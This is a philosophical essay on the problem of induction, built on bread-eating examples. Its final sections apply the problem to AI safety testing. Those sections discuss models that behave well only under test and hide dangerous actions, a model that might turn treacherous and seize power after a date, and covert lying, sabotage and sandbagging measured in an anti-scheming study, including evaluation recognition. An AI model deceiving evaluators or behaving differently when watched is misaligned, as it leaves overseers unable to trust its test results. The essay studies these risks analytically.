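Enoch and Schechter also suggest how practice could provide evidence after all. Scientific and everyday reasoning have been very successful, and this success would be mysterious if inference to the best explanation were unreliable, so that method is probably reliable. This argument uses the very method it supports, which would usually disqualify it, just as an astrologer can't defend astrology by consulting the stars. They argue that this circularity may be acceptable when the method is basic and already justified, because we can then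 use the method without first knowing that it is reliable. If they are right, the long success of our practice is an epistemic reason to trust induction, but, as on Qu's reading of Hume, only for people who were already justified in relying on it.

### Which regularities?

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that presupposing that nature is uniform is not enough to determine what we should predict. He defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future time and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Both patterns have held without exception, but if emeralds go on being green, the ones we dig up after that time will be green, and if they go on being grue, those emeralds will be blue.

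The same trick works on bread. Call a loaf "nourisonous" if someone eats it before midnight tonight and it nourishes, or if someone eats it later and it poisons. All ten of the woman's loaves have been nourisonous. If the eleventh is for breakfast tomorrow and she applies Laplace's rule to this word, she gets an 11/12 chance that the loaf will be nourisonous, and so will poison her. Eating it is then worth 1/12 × 10 + 11/12 × (−50) = −45. When she described the same ten loaves as nourishing, the rule made eating the eleventh worth +5.

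A natural reply is that "nourisonous" is not a proper word for a regularity, because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered that whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with. As well as "grue", he invented "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the time and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the time, and bleen otherwise", and to him our word would seem to change its application at that time.

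The argument from action faces a serious problem. Whatever happens tomorrow will continue *some* pattern in what has happened already, so the bare claim that nature is uniform rules out almost nothing. Agents also don't need to project one pattern rather than another in order to act. A woman who projected "nourisonous" would expect bread to feed her tonight and poison her tomorrow, but she could still deliberate perfectly well. She would eat a large supper and plan to fast. She has definite expectations and treats her acts as means to her ends, so she satisfies every premise about means and ends.

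Wright thinks this may be the most important difficulty for the attempt to show that induction is the best policy available. His own argument from deliberation seems to have the same gap. It entitles us to trust that there are many regularities we can find, but it gives us no way to tell whether "bread nourishes" or "bread is nourisonous" describes one of them. Elsewhere in the paper, he raises a similar worry about what exists. If our only reason for believing in matter is that rational thought needs some such category, he asks, what would stop other people from being entitled to believe in wood spirits and gods?

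Enoch and Schechter do not mind if their account also justifies a method very close to our own, because where ours failed, a close relative would probably fail too. Other methods may then help us choose between the two, perhaps including a method of preferring whatever comes more naturally, as W. V. Quine suggested about green and grue. Wild methods do not qualify, because nobody could succeed by using them. One example is a community that reasons by counter-induction, expecting whatever has happened most often to stop happening. These people may have no other method to use if counter-induction fails, but they are still not justified in using it, because they could not have succeeded with it.

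A method that projects "nourisonous" falls between those cases. It agrees with ours about every loaf that anyone has eaten but disagrees about every loaf from midnight on. If bread is about to become poisonous, the woman who projects "nourisonous" will do well and the rest of us will not, so our method isn't indispensable. Enoch and Schechter can say that such a world is too remote from ours to count. We surely all think so, but we think it because we have projected "nourishing".

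Goodman's own solution appealed to practice. He argued that we should project "green" rather than "grue" because people have used "green", and words that apply to the same things, in many past predictions, but have hardly ever used "grue" in one. He called this entrenchment. It picks out which regularities count, which the argument about means and ends could not do. But entrenchment is a fact about how we use words. Even if Goodman is right that it explains which inductive inferences we treat as good, it would be remarkable if nature had to conform to our habits of description.

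We often have more reason to expect a particular loaf to nourish us than the familiarity of the word "nourishing". A biologist who understands digestion has a reason to expect that bread will nourish us tomorrow as it does today, because the way the body breaks down starch doesn't depend on whether it is past midnight. Norton and others mean this kind of support when they say that each inductive inference rests on its own facts, and it is much more useful in practice than the claim that nature is uniform. But the biologist learned about starch from experiments that ended before tonight, and she reached her conclusions by projecting "starch" and "digests" instead of invented rival terms that would have fitted her results equally well.

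## The argument that induction is the best available bet

A biologist who expects tomorrow's bread to digest like today's is making a bet based on past cases. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach argued that such bets are worth making even though nobody can show that they are likely to succeed. He compared us to a patient whom only an operation could save.

### The straight rule

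Whether a method succeeds depends on its aim. Reichenbach thought the aim of induction was to find series of events in which the frequency of some outcome converges to a limit. Suppose that after eating each loaf of bread, we calculate the share of loaves so far that have nourished us. This share has a limit if it eventually comes as close as we like to some fixed number and stays that close.

Reichenbach's rule, which philosophers call the straight rule, is to estimate that the limit equals the observed frequency. If ten loaves out of ten have nourished us, we estimate that the limit is 1, and if sixty out of a hundred have, 0.60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he called such an estimate a posit, a statement that we treat as true in the way a gambler backs a horse. We revise it after every observation.

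His argument compares methods in an orderly world, where the frequency has a limit, and a disorderly one, where it has none:

| | Orderly world | Disorderly world |
|---|---|---|
| Straight rule | Finds the limit eventually | Fails, since there is no limit |
| Another method | May or may not find it | Fails, since there is no limit |

The straight rule never does worse than another method at finding the limit eventually, and it does better than some. The proof that it succeeds in the orderly world is short:

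1. Suppose that the frequency has a limit *p*, and choose any margin of error, however small.
2. By the definition of a limit, there is some number *N* such that the observed frequency is within that margin of *p* after *N* observations and ever afterwards.
3. The straight rule's posit is always the observed frequency.
4. So after *N* observations, every posit is within the chosen margin of *p*.

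This proof avoids Hume's circle because it doesn't assume that nature is uniform. It only describes what will happen if the series has a limit. But it doesn't specify how large *N* is. A person using the straight rule may be close to the limit after ten loaves or still far from it after ten billion, and she can't tell which.

A world with no limit may also be easier to predict than the table suggests. Suppose loaves come in runs of one good, two bad, four good, eight bad, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The share of good loaves swings between 1/3 and about 2/3 forever, so it has no limit, yet anyone who notices the pattern can predict every loaf. Reichenbach could reply that the straight rule works if applied to the lengths of the runs, since every run so far has been twice as long as the last. That is true, but then we have to decide which series to project, the problem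 Goodman raised with "grue".

Reichenbach also considered a soothsayer who predicts the future reliably without using induction. He argued that we would still need induction to discover that she was reliable, because we would have to check her record. This shows that induction about methods could lead us to her, but not that projecting the frequency of good loaves would work as well as asking her.

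Another difficulty is that trying can do harm. Reichenbach compared us to a man who wants to fish in unexplored waters and might as well cast his net, since otherwise he will certainly catch nothing. Marc Lange points out that this assumes the fisherman has nothing to lose. The patient does have something to lose. Suppose he will live for one more month without the operation, and the operation will either give him twenty years or kill him at once. If he wants to maximize his expected lifespan, he should have it only if the chance of success is above 1 in 240. That threshold is low, but a physician who can say only that nothing else could save him has not shown that the operation meets it.

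### Sixty good loaves in a hundred

Many other rules find the limit too. We can take the straight rule and add any correction that shrinks to zero as the observations accumulate. Suppose that one buyer uses the straight rule and another adds 30/*n* to the observed frequency after *n* loaves. After sixty good loaves in a hundred, the first buyer posits 0.60 and the second posits 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90. If the frequency stays at 0.60, the second buyer's posit falls to 0.63 after a thousand loaves and 0.603 after ten thousand. (Early on, his figure can be greater than 1, so he needs to cap it at 1, but this makes no difference to the limit.)

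The proof works equally well for both buyers, but they should do different things. Suppose that each takes the posit as the chance that the next loaf will nourish, and that the stakes are as before, with +10 for nourishment, −50 for poison and 0 for refusing. The value of eating is then:

- for the first buyer, 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × (−50) = −14
- for the second buyer, 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−50) = +4

So the first should refuse the loaf and the second should eat it. A different correction could give any other figure after a hundred loaves. Adding −55/*n*, for example, gives 0.05. Reichenbach's argument therefore permits every possible estimate after any finite number of observations, and people always act after a finite number.

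Reichenbach knew about these rival rules but preferred his own, the straight rule, for two reasons. The first was that it is simpler to use. Simplicity is a fair reason for choosing between rules that give nearly the same answer, but here the answers differ by 0.30, and a simpler rule is not obviously more accurate. His second reason was that the straight rule carries the smallest risk. But if the limit is really 0.85, the second buyer is much closer to it after a hundred loaves. To show that the first buyer runs less risk, Reichenbach would need some reason to think that limits tend to lie near early frequencies, and he had agreed that nobody could show this.

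Formal learning theorists, who developed Reichenbach's approach further, try to narrow the choice of method by adding other aims, such as reaching the truth with as few changes of mind as possible. Suppose the question is whether every loaf from a bakery is wholesome. A woman who answers yes until she meets a bad loaf, and no from then on, changes her mind at most once. A man who starts with no, before anyone has found a bad loaf, must switch to yes after some number of good loaves, or he will never reach the truth if all the loaves are good. If a bad loaf then turns up, he has to switch back. Her method needs fewer changes in the worst case, which is a reason to generalize from the good loaves now rather than later.

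This argument improves on Reichenbach's, but the reason it gives is still practical. Someone who wants to avoid changing his mind has a reason to answer as the woman does, although her answer may be false. The result also depends on which possibilities we consider at the start, and philosophers disagree about how much of Hume's problem it solves. It doesn't help the two buyers, who already know that some of the loaves are bad and need to estimate how many.

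### Betting on whoever has predicted best

Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher at Düsseldorf, wanted a guarantee for short runs as well as long ones. He applies induction to the track records of prediction methods and calls this meta-induction, to distinguish it from object-induction, which projects patterns in ordinary events. Suppose a baker, a chemist, an oracle and several other people each predict whether the next loaf will nourish. The meta-inductivist hears their predictions before making her own, and she knows how accurate each has been.

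The meta-inductivist might simply copy whoever has the best record, but this can fail badly. Suppose two predictors, Ann and Bob, always disagree, and she copies Ann whenever their records are tied. She starts by copying Ann, but Bob is right about the first loaf. She copies Bob for the second, and Ann is right. Their records are now tied, so she copies Ann again, and Bob is right. If this continues, Ann and Bob are each right half the time, while the meta-inductivist is always wrong.

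Schurz's remedy is to predict a weighted average of the others' predictions. Everyone gives a number between 0 and 1 for each loaf, and loses between 0 and 1 depending on how far that number was from the outcome. In one version of his method, a predictor whose total success so far is *s* gets the weight *e*<sup>η*s*</sup>, where η is a positive number that controls how quickly the weights respond to success. With ten predictors and a planned run of 1,000 rounds, a suitable η is about 0.136. A predictor forty successes ahead of another then has more than 200 times as much weight. Ann and Bob never differ by more than one success, so the average of their predictions stays near 1/2, and the meta-inductivist does about as well as they do.

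The guarantee comes from a branch of machine learning that studies prediction with expert advice. Let *L* be the meta-inductivist's total loss over *n* rounds, and let *L*\* be the total loss of the best of *m* predictors. For a run whose length we know in advance, the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Since a predictor's success is the number of rounds minus their loss, we get the same weighted averages if we give each predictor the weight *e* to the power of −η times their total loss. At the start every weight is 1, so the weights add up to *m*.
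2. At the end, the sum of the weights is at least *e*<sup>−η*L*\*</sup>, because the best predictor alone contributes that much.
3. If the meta-inductivist loses ℓ in some round, the predictors with most of the weight must have done badly too, and the sum shrinks. In each round it is multiplied by at most *e*<sup>−ηℓ + η²/8</sup>.
4. Combining these facts gives *L* − *L*\* ≤ (ln *m*)/η + η*n*/8.
5. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln *m*/*n*). Dividing by *n* then gives an average shortfall of at most √(ln *m*/(2*n*)) per round.

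With ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, this is √(ln 10/2000), or about 0.034. With only ten rounds, it is about 0.34. If the number of rounds isn't known in advance, the known guarantee is weaker. Spelda and Stritecky's *Human Induction in Machine Learning* gives a bound of 1.78 × √(ln *m*/*n*) that holds after every round, or about 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.85 after ten. No one can lose more than 1 in a round, so a bound of 0.85 rules out very little.

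The proof assumes nothing about how the events come about. They could be regular, random, or chosen by an enemy who knew the meta-inductivist's method and wanted to thwart her. But the list of predictors must be finite, and she must know what each of them predicts and how well each has done. Losses must lie between fixed limits and be convex, which here means that an averaged prediction never loses more than the average of the losses of the predictions in it. She can satisfy convexity when she states a number, but not when she has to say yes or no, as she does when she eats or refuses a loaf. She could then choose at random, with the weighted average as her chance of saying yes, but the guarantee would apply only to her expected loss.

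The guarantee is much better than Reichenbach's, since it applies to a definite number of rounds, but it compares her only with the other predictors. If they all predict badly, she may too. It also limits her average loss, not her loss in the next round. An average shortfall of 0.034 per round over 1,000 rounds is about 34 in total, so she could make 34 more complete mistakes than the best predictor without violating the bound. If one of those mistakes would kill her, she can't count on later rounds to make up for it.

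She also needs the predictors to have different records. Suppose one projects "nourishing" and another projects "nourisonous". They make the same predictions until midnight, so they have identical records and equal weights. Their predictions about tomorrow's breakfast differ, and if they are the only predictors, she gives it a 1/2 chance of being nourishing. She will soon learn which to trust, but not until she or someone else eats breakfast.

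Justifying meta-induction does not yet justify ordinary induction, so Schurz adds a second step. Inductive methods have predicted much better than oracles or guessing, so a meta-inductivist ought to favour them now. He argues that this isn't circular, because the mathematical results already justify judging methods by their records.

This step does not justify following induction whatever happens. If ordinary induction began to fail tomorrow, the meta-inductivist would shift weight to other methods. Tom Sterkenburg argues that the step therefore supports inductive predictions about the next case but not general conclusions, such as that bread nourishes. Even for the next case, the step works only if ordinary induction has done so much better than its rivals that it has nearly all the weight. Schurz tries to extend the argument to general conclusions in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive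 Generalizations* (2024). Henderson, in *Crossing Levels* (2023), is not persuaded that the justification passes from meta-induction to ordinary induction at all.

Despite this objection, Sterkenburg concludes in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2019) that Schurz's argument comes "remarkably close" to an actual justification of induction, though with qualifications. In a second 2019 paper, he argues that the guarantee must also cover a growing pool of methods. This seems reasonable, because scientists often invent new methods, and a method invented in the five-hundredth round has no record for the meta-inductivist to judge.

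Schurz has given a good practical reason to consult predictors' records, provided that there are many predictions to make and no single mistake is ruinous. He has not shown that the predictors with the best records are likely to be right next time. His proof guarantees only that if they start to fail, someone who follows them will switch before falling far behind the other predictors on average.

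### No free lunch

A theorem in machine learning seems to rule out even a modest preference for induction. David Wolpert proved several versions of it in 1996 and called them no-free-lunch theorems. They concern learning algorithms, which use observed cases to predict unobserved ones.

Suppose that loaves differ only in being white or brown and fresh or stale, and that every loaf of a given kind has the same effect. We have tried three of the four kinds:

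| Kind of loaf | Result |
|---|---|
| Fresh white | Nourishes |
| Fresh brown | Nourishes |
| Stale white | Nourishes |
| Stale brown | Not yet tried |

There are sixteen ways to label the four kinds as nourishing or poisonous. Two fit our observations, one in which stale brown bread nourishes and one in which it poisons. Whatever an algorithm predicts, it is right in one case and wrong in the other. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general formula. If there are *n* kinds and *k* possible labels, and we have seen the labels of *m* kinds, then *k*<sup>*n*−*m*</sup> labellings remain, divided equally among the possible labels of any untried kind. If we have tried sixty of a hundred kinds of loaf, more than a trillion labellings remain.

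If we give every labelling the same weight, all algorithms have the same expected error on untried kinds. This generalises the equal-weight calculation about the woman's eleventh loaf. The example assumes, as a concession to Hume's opponent, that fresh white bread will always do what it has done before. We can recover Hume's own doubt by treating each loaf, with its date, as a separate kind.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of someone who predicts each morning whether his oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction algorithms. Every algorithm is right every day in one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three, and wrong every day in one. So an algorithm that expects the opposite of whatever has happened so far has the same range of results as one that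 expects more of the same.

Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, calls Wolpert's theorem a "radicalized version" of Hume's scepticism. The theorem gives the meta-inductivist the same expected success as someone who guesses, but this is consistent with Schurz's own result. Wolpert averages each method's error over all possible histories, whereas Schurz's guarantee compares the meta-inductivist with the best predictor within each history. Both results can hold because, in almost all long histories, no predictor on a short list does much better than chance. For example, a given yes-or-no predictor gets at least 600 of 1,000 predictions right in fewer than one in a billion possible histories. When such a history occurs, the meta-inductivist keeps up with that predictor, but these histories are too rare to affect the average.

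The two men disagree about what follows from the guarantee. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts it but says that, under the usual form of Bayesian decision theory, such comparisons give no reason to prefer one method to another. He also denies that his theorems assume that all histories are equally probable. He says the averaging is only a mathematical tool, and that a similar theorem applies to people who assign unequal probabilities. Under that theorem, if one algorithm does better than another on some assignments of probability, it does correspondingly worse on the rest.

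Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that this repeats the original assumption at a higher level, because averaging equally over all assignments of probability amounts to treating all histories as equally probable. He seems right about that. (His own illustration, which averages over all possible chances of a single event, proves less than he needs. If one unknown chance governs a whole series of loaves, that kind of averaging gives Laplace's rule, which does learn from experience.)

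Schurz then argues that equal weighting is a bad assumption for a reasoner to start from. Over an infinite run, it gives zero probability to the whole set of histories in which meta-induction does better than inferior methods. There are infinitely many such histories, and only in them can an intelligent method help. Someone who gives them no probability therefore assumes in advance that experience will be useless. For short runs, Schurz makes the weaker claim that meta-induction achieves high success when events are regular and avoids severe losses when they are not, though with a small shortfall.

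This is a good reason not to begin with equal weights, but it doesn't show which unequal weights to use. In the bread example, Schurz can say we shouldn't be certain in advance that we can learn nothing about stale brown bread from colour and freshness, but he still has no argument that such bread will probably nourish us.

Wolpert also objects to the claim that meta-induction will succeed if any method does. For any method that favours whatever has worked, there is an opposite method that favours whatever has failed, and on some assignments of probability the opposite method beats chance while the original does not. Schurz agrees, but points out that this happens only when the meta-inductivist cannot see the opposite method's predictions. If she can see them, she will start to follow that method as its record improves. The claim therefore holds only for methods whose predictions she can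 see, and a successful method may not be among them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald more directly question Wolpert's starting assumption of equal weighting. Other researchers had already observed that equal weighting rules out learning, which explains why it makes all algorithms equally good. Wolpert had challenged anyone who preferred one algorithm to justify an unequal weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify the equal weighting, and that he has given no good reason for it.

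They accept a weaker theorem that doesn't need equal weights. For any algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. But they argue that many standard algorithms need something else besides data, namely a model, which is a restricted set of hypotheses to choose from. In the bread example, we might consider only the four hypotheses on which freshness decides everything:

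- all loaves nourish
- no loaves nourish
- only fresh loaves nourish
- only stale loaves nourish

Our three observations rule out every hypothesis but the first, so if one of the four is true, stale brown bread will nourish us. With less tidy data, a common method is to choose the hypothesis that has made the fewest mistakes so far. If there are four hypotheses and we have tried a hundred loaves, the expected error rate of our choice exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most √(ln 4/200), or about 0.083. Someone who chose the hypothesis with the most mistakes would tend towards the worst of the four. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the first method is better justified than the second, whichever model we give it.

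The formula has the same form as Schurz's, but unlike his, it requires the hundred loaves and the later ones to be independent samples from a single unchanging source. If the miller changes his grain after the hundredth loaf, the guarantee no longer holds. The justification also depends on the model. If colour matters when bread is stale, none of the four hypotheses is correct, and we cannot tell this from our three observations.

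Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit both limits. We need some reason to think that freshness matters and colour doesn't, and that reason will probably come from earlier experience with bread, which relied on assumptions of its own. They conclude that the question of what finally justifies an algorithm's conclusions is just the original problem of induction. Their argument defends particular choices of method against the charge that all methods are equally good. This is useful to someone who already has grounds for a model, but the argument was never meant to supply those grounds.

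### Popper's advice and Salmon's question

Karl Popper thought that Hume was right about induction and that science could do without it. In his view, a scientist proposes a bold theory, deduces predictions from it and tries to refute it. If the theory is that all bread nourishes, and one loaf poisons someone, the theory is false. This inference is deductive, so Hume's argument does not apply to it. Popper called a theory that has passed severe tests "corroborated". He insisted that calling a theory corroborated only reports how it has done so far and does not predict how it will do.

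People still have to decide what to eat, and Popper advised them to act on the best-tested theory. He called this choice rational but denied that there could be good reasons to expect it to succeed. So if someone told Popper that eating breakfast refuted his doubts, he could answer that he was acting on a conjecture that had survived criticism, without claiming that it would hold this time.

Wesley Salmon asked in 1981 why past tests should guide a choice about the future. Suppose a traveller can cross a river by either of two bridges. The engineer of the first relied on a theory that has passed many severe tests, and the engineer of the second relied on an untested one. Popper would tell her to take the first. If he thinks that bridge is more likely to hold because its theory has passed the tests, he is using induction. Otherwise, the tests seem irrelevant to her choice.

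The difficulty is worse when several theories have survived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are always many unrefuted hypotheses, some of which contradict one another, and that deduction alone gives no reason to prefer any of them. The theory that bread is nourisonous has passed every test that the theory that bread is nourishing has passed. Neither theory's predictions about loaves eaten after midnight have been tested, so the lack of testing gives a follower of Popper no reason to prefer the ordinary theory.

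Alan Musgrave defended Popper by distinguishing a reason for *believing* something from a reason for *what* we believe. Surviving serious criticism may make a theory reasonable to believe without making it any more probable. A follower of Popper can then say that the traveller is reasonable to trust the first bridge. But this relies on the principle that beliefs which have survived criticism are reasonable, and Salmon could ask why the traveller should follow that principle when her aim is to reach the other side. If surviving criticism has no connection with being true, it is hard to see how the principle helps her.

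David Miller went further, and thought that Popper's followers should stop looking for reasons in favour of theories altogether. On his view, tests eliminate mistakes, and we act on whatever is left because we have nothing against it. This is consistent, and it explains why, once a loaf has poisoned someone, we should not act on the theory that all bread nourishes. But the traveller has nothing against the untested theory either, so Miller's answer gives her no reason to prefer the first bridge.

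Elimination also rules out less than one might hope. An oracle's first mistake refutes the claim that she is always right, but not the claim that she will be right from tomorrow on. Because of her record, almost everyone would refuse to act on the second claim, and this refusal is hard to explain without saying that her past mistakes make future ones more likely.

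## What passing tests shows about an AI model

Most people would cross a bridge whose engineer relied on a well-tested theory, whatever they think of Popper. Companies that develop AI models make a similar choice when they decide whether to release one. These models are programs that, after training on large amounts of text and other data, answer questions or carry out tasks using other software. Before release, the company gives the model test tasks and counts how often it does something it should not. If the model fails rarely enough, the company releases it and expects it to generalise, that is, to behave in new conditions as it did in training or testing.

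Everybody relies on induction, including people who doubt this expectation, but that does not make any particular inference sound. It is therefore a poor argument, as it stands, for relying on a model that has passed its tests as we rely on bread, though doubters may meet it as a modern form of the objection from practice. The neighbours who ate bread made from the bad flour and those who stopped eating it were all relying on induction.

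The appeal to practice has some force against someone who has only a global doubt, because that doubt gives him no more reason to avoid a tested model than to avoid bread. To judge the appeal, we therefore need to know whether the case against relying on tests is a global doubt or a local doubt about AI models.

### Two inductions

Machine learning researchers usually train a model on one part of their data and use the rest to test how often it is right about examples it was not trained on. Spelda and Stritecky point out that people who then use the model depend on two inductions. First, the model projects patterns from the training examples onto new ones, and its test score measures how well it does this. Second, people infer that the conditions of use will resemble the test closely enough for the score to hold. The score cannot support the second inference because it contains no information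 about the conditions of use.

Statistical theory can justify the inference from test results to later cases only by making an assumption, usually that the training, test and later cases are independent samples from one unchanging source. A weaker assumption allows for several sources, provided that the correct answers do not depend on the order in which the cases arrive. Spelda and Stritecky argue that either assumption is itself an induction, so using it to justify the inference would be circular in the way Hume described. They recommend giving up the claim that the inference is reliable, and using Schurz's method to favour the ways of training models that have carried over best to new cases so far.

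The same circularity is a problem for anyone who tests anything, so this part of their case is a global doubt. But they also mention two problems more specific to machine learning. Models often learn patterns that predict well in the training and test data but probably exist nowhere else. Some models also face adversaries who deliberately produce cases unlike the ones in the tests.

### The case that tests cannot establish safety

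The philosopher Marcus Arvan has argued for several years that tests cannot show that an AI model is safe. His *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (2022) starts from a problem familiar to experimental scientists, that a finding made under one set of conditions may not hold under another. He compares a model in testing to a child who has learned to please parents and teachers, but whose behaviour after leaving for college no one can predict. Programmers cannot know with any certainty what a model has learned, he argues, so one that behaves well in a restricted setting may be following a goal that leads to very different behaviour outside it. He also cites the failure of the chatbot Tay, which began making racist statements within a day of its release.

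We can set out this kind of argument as follows:

1. Tests show how a model behaves under test conditions.
2. The conditions of use differ from test conditions.
3. We may project behaviour from one set of conditions to another only if we know why the behaviour occurs.
4. Nobody knows why a large AI model behaves as it does.
5. So we may not project a model's good behaviour in tests to its use.

The third premise sounds right for cars. Engineers know that a car's frame absorbs the force of a collision whether a dummy or a driver is inside. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly argues that we can anticipate an AI model's responses to new inputs only by understanding how the whole system is organised. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model.) Developers lacked this understanding, at least until recently. *An Approach to Technical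 AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes certifying a model by analysing it so well that nobody would have to check all its possible inputs and outputs, but says researchers were "currently far from" doing this.

A record gathered under many different conditions is some reason to expect more of the same, even without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and people trusted bread long before they had heard of starch. An explanation still helps, because without one we have to guess which differences in conditions matter and test those, and we may miss some.

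A record also loses its value when the thing tested changes. Bakers change their recipes slowly, but a developer may retrain a model or connect it to new software within months, and the old results then describe a system that nobody uses any more.

Arvan made a stronger claim in January 2025, in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He compares two functions a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both fit everything the model does before that date. Arvan says infinitely many misaligned functions, meaning ones that conflict with human values, always fit the same test data. He concludes, and claims to have proved, that safety testing can provide at best an illusion of safety.

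That midnight has passed, and no model has taken power. This counts against the function with that date in it, but not against one with a later date. The same trick turned nourishing loaves into "nourisonous" ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* coins the word "saferous" for a model that is safe only while some condition from its training still holds.

### Bridges, medicines and policemen

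A natural reply is that this argument proves too much, because if the existence of rival claims that fit the same results made testing worthless, nobody should cross a bridge or take a pill. A bridge's fifty years of carrying traffic fit the claim that it will keep standing, but they fit equally well the claim that it will stand only until next Tuesday. There are as many possible dates for the bridge to collapse as for the model to start misbehaving. The same is true of a medicine that has cured every patient so far.

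Arvan might answer that we understand steel but not language models. That is true, and it is a good reason to treat them differently, but the argument about infinitely many functions doesn't support that distinction. Our knowledge of steel comes from past observations, which also fit the hypothesis that steel is strong only until next Tuesday.

His own remedy has the same difficulty. He thinks we can get AI models to behave adequately only the way we get each other to, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But if the threat of prison has deterred a man all his life, his record fits "deterred until next Tuesday" as well as it fits "always deterred". If we cannot infer a model's future conduct from its past conduct, we cannot infer the future effects of punishment from its past effects either, and we would have no reason to prefer a police force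 to a safety test.

So the reply succeeds against the general form of the claim. Someone who acts on induction everywhere else cannot consistently use global doubt as a special reason to distrust AI models. This is the best use of the objection from practice, though it doesn't refute global doubt itself.

The reply does not answer the 2022 argument insofar as that argument rests on particular differences between tests and use. Engineers and doctors take such differences seriously. A drug trial that included only healthy adults does not satisfy a doctor who has to treat a newborn baby, and being told that we all rely on induction would not change her mind. Anyone who appeals to people's reliance on medicines must also consider the cases where people refuse to rely on them.

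Testing may also work less well for AI models than for cars. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* says that the worst result of a flaw in a car tends to be a handful of accidents, after which the maker recalls the car and changes the design, so problems come to light while the stakes are fairly low. A model, unlike a bridge, might also pass its tests because it is "good at hiding its dangerous actions" rather than because it is safe. The essay calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who passed drug tests for years while doping.

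### What a thousand passes rule out

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 tests and it passes them all. Assume for now that the tests are independent and that use resembles testing, so the model has the same chance *p* of failing each time. The chance of 1,000 passes is then (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. If *p* is 0.3%, this is 0.997<sup>1000</sup>, or just under 5%, and a higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. Statisticians therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

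This result is useful but limited. A model that answers a million questions a day could get nearly 3,000 of them wrong without exceeding that rate. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If the 1,000 tests were really ten situations, each repeated a hundred times, and the model always did the same thing in the same situation, they would count as only ten tests, and the bound would be about 26%. Covering the possibilities is hard. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) explains that the number of samples needed to cover them equally well grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can vary. Ten features that can each take three values give 59,049 combinations, and people can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything.

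The assumption that use resembles testing is more troublesome. Suppose that before testing we give some credence to three possibilities:

| The model is | Before testing | Chance of 1,000 passes | After 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound everywhere | 90% | 1 | 94.7% |
| Failing 1% of the time everywhere | 5% | 0.00004 | 0.0002% |
| Sound only in tests | 5% | 1 | 5.3% |

To get the last column, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of 1,000 passes and divide by the sum of these products, which is almost exactly 0.95. The tests nearly rule out a model that fails 1% of the time everywhere, since its chance of passing all of them is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. But a model that is sound only in tests is certain to pass. Its probability rises slightly, from 5% to 5.3%, because part of the probability lost by the other faulty model shifts to it, and a million more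 passes would leave it at 5.3%.

Arvan is therefore right that no amount of testing can distinguish between possibilities that predict the same results in every test. But he is wrong if he infers that misaligned possibilities must be likely because there are infinitely many. We could give one date of treachery a probability of 0.5%, the next 0.25%, the next 0.125%, and so on forever, and the total would be only 1%. That total depends on how likely we thought treachery was to begin with, and we can't settle that by counting functions.

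If the starting figure of 5% came only from the thought that anything may change, we would also have to give a 5% chance that a bridge is sound only during inspections. Nobody does, and the reply about proving too much applies. If the figure came from evidence that some models behave differently when tested, it would be a local doubt, which further evidence could raise or lower.

A different kind of test could greatly lower the probability that the model is sound only in tests. Suppose that such a model would fail 1% of the time in use, and that a developer finds more realistic tests, half of which the model can't distinguish from use. It would then fail 0.5% of these tests on average, and its chance of passing 1,000 of them would be 0.995<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.7%. If the model does pass them all, the probability drops from 5.3% to about 0.04%, because a model that is sound only in tests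 could have failed them.

That works only because the imagined failures are fairly common. If the model would fail once in a million uses, it would almost certainly pass the same 1,000 realistic tests, so passing them would leave the probability at about 5.3%.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The hypothesis "sound only in tests" was true of those cars, and drivers could not have discovered this by repeating the usual tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, but the concern with AI models is that training may produce something similar unintentionally.

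In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported a study of this kind with OpenAI. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes 26 evaluations that measured covert actions, such as lying, sabotage and deliberately underperforming. The researchers treated these actions as possible precursors to scheming, by which they mean pursuing a long-term secret plan. They did not claim to have caught models scheming.

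They then tried to train the behaviour away by teaching versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. According to OpenAI, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. A few serious failures remained.

OpenAI also warned that the results might be confounded, because the models may have become better at recognising evaluations. The figures would fall whether a model behaved well because it had learned the rules or because it had noticed the test, but only learning the rules would make it safer in use.

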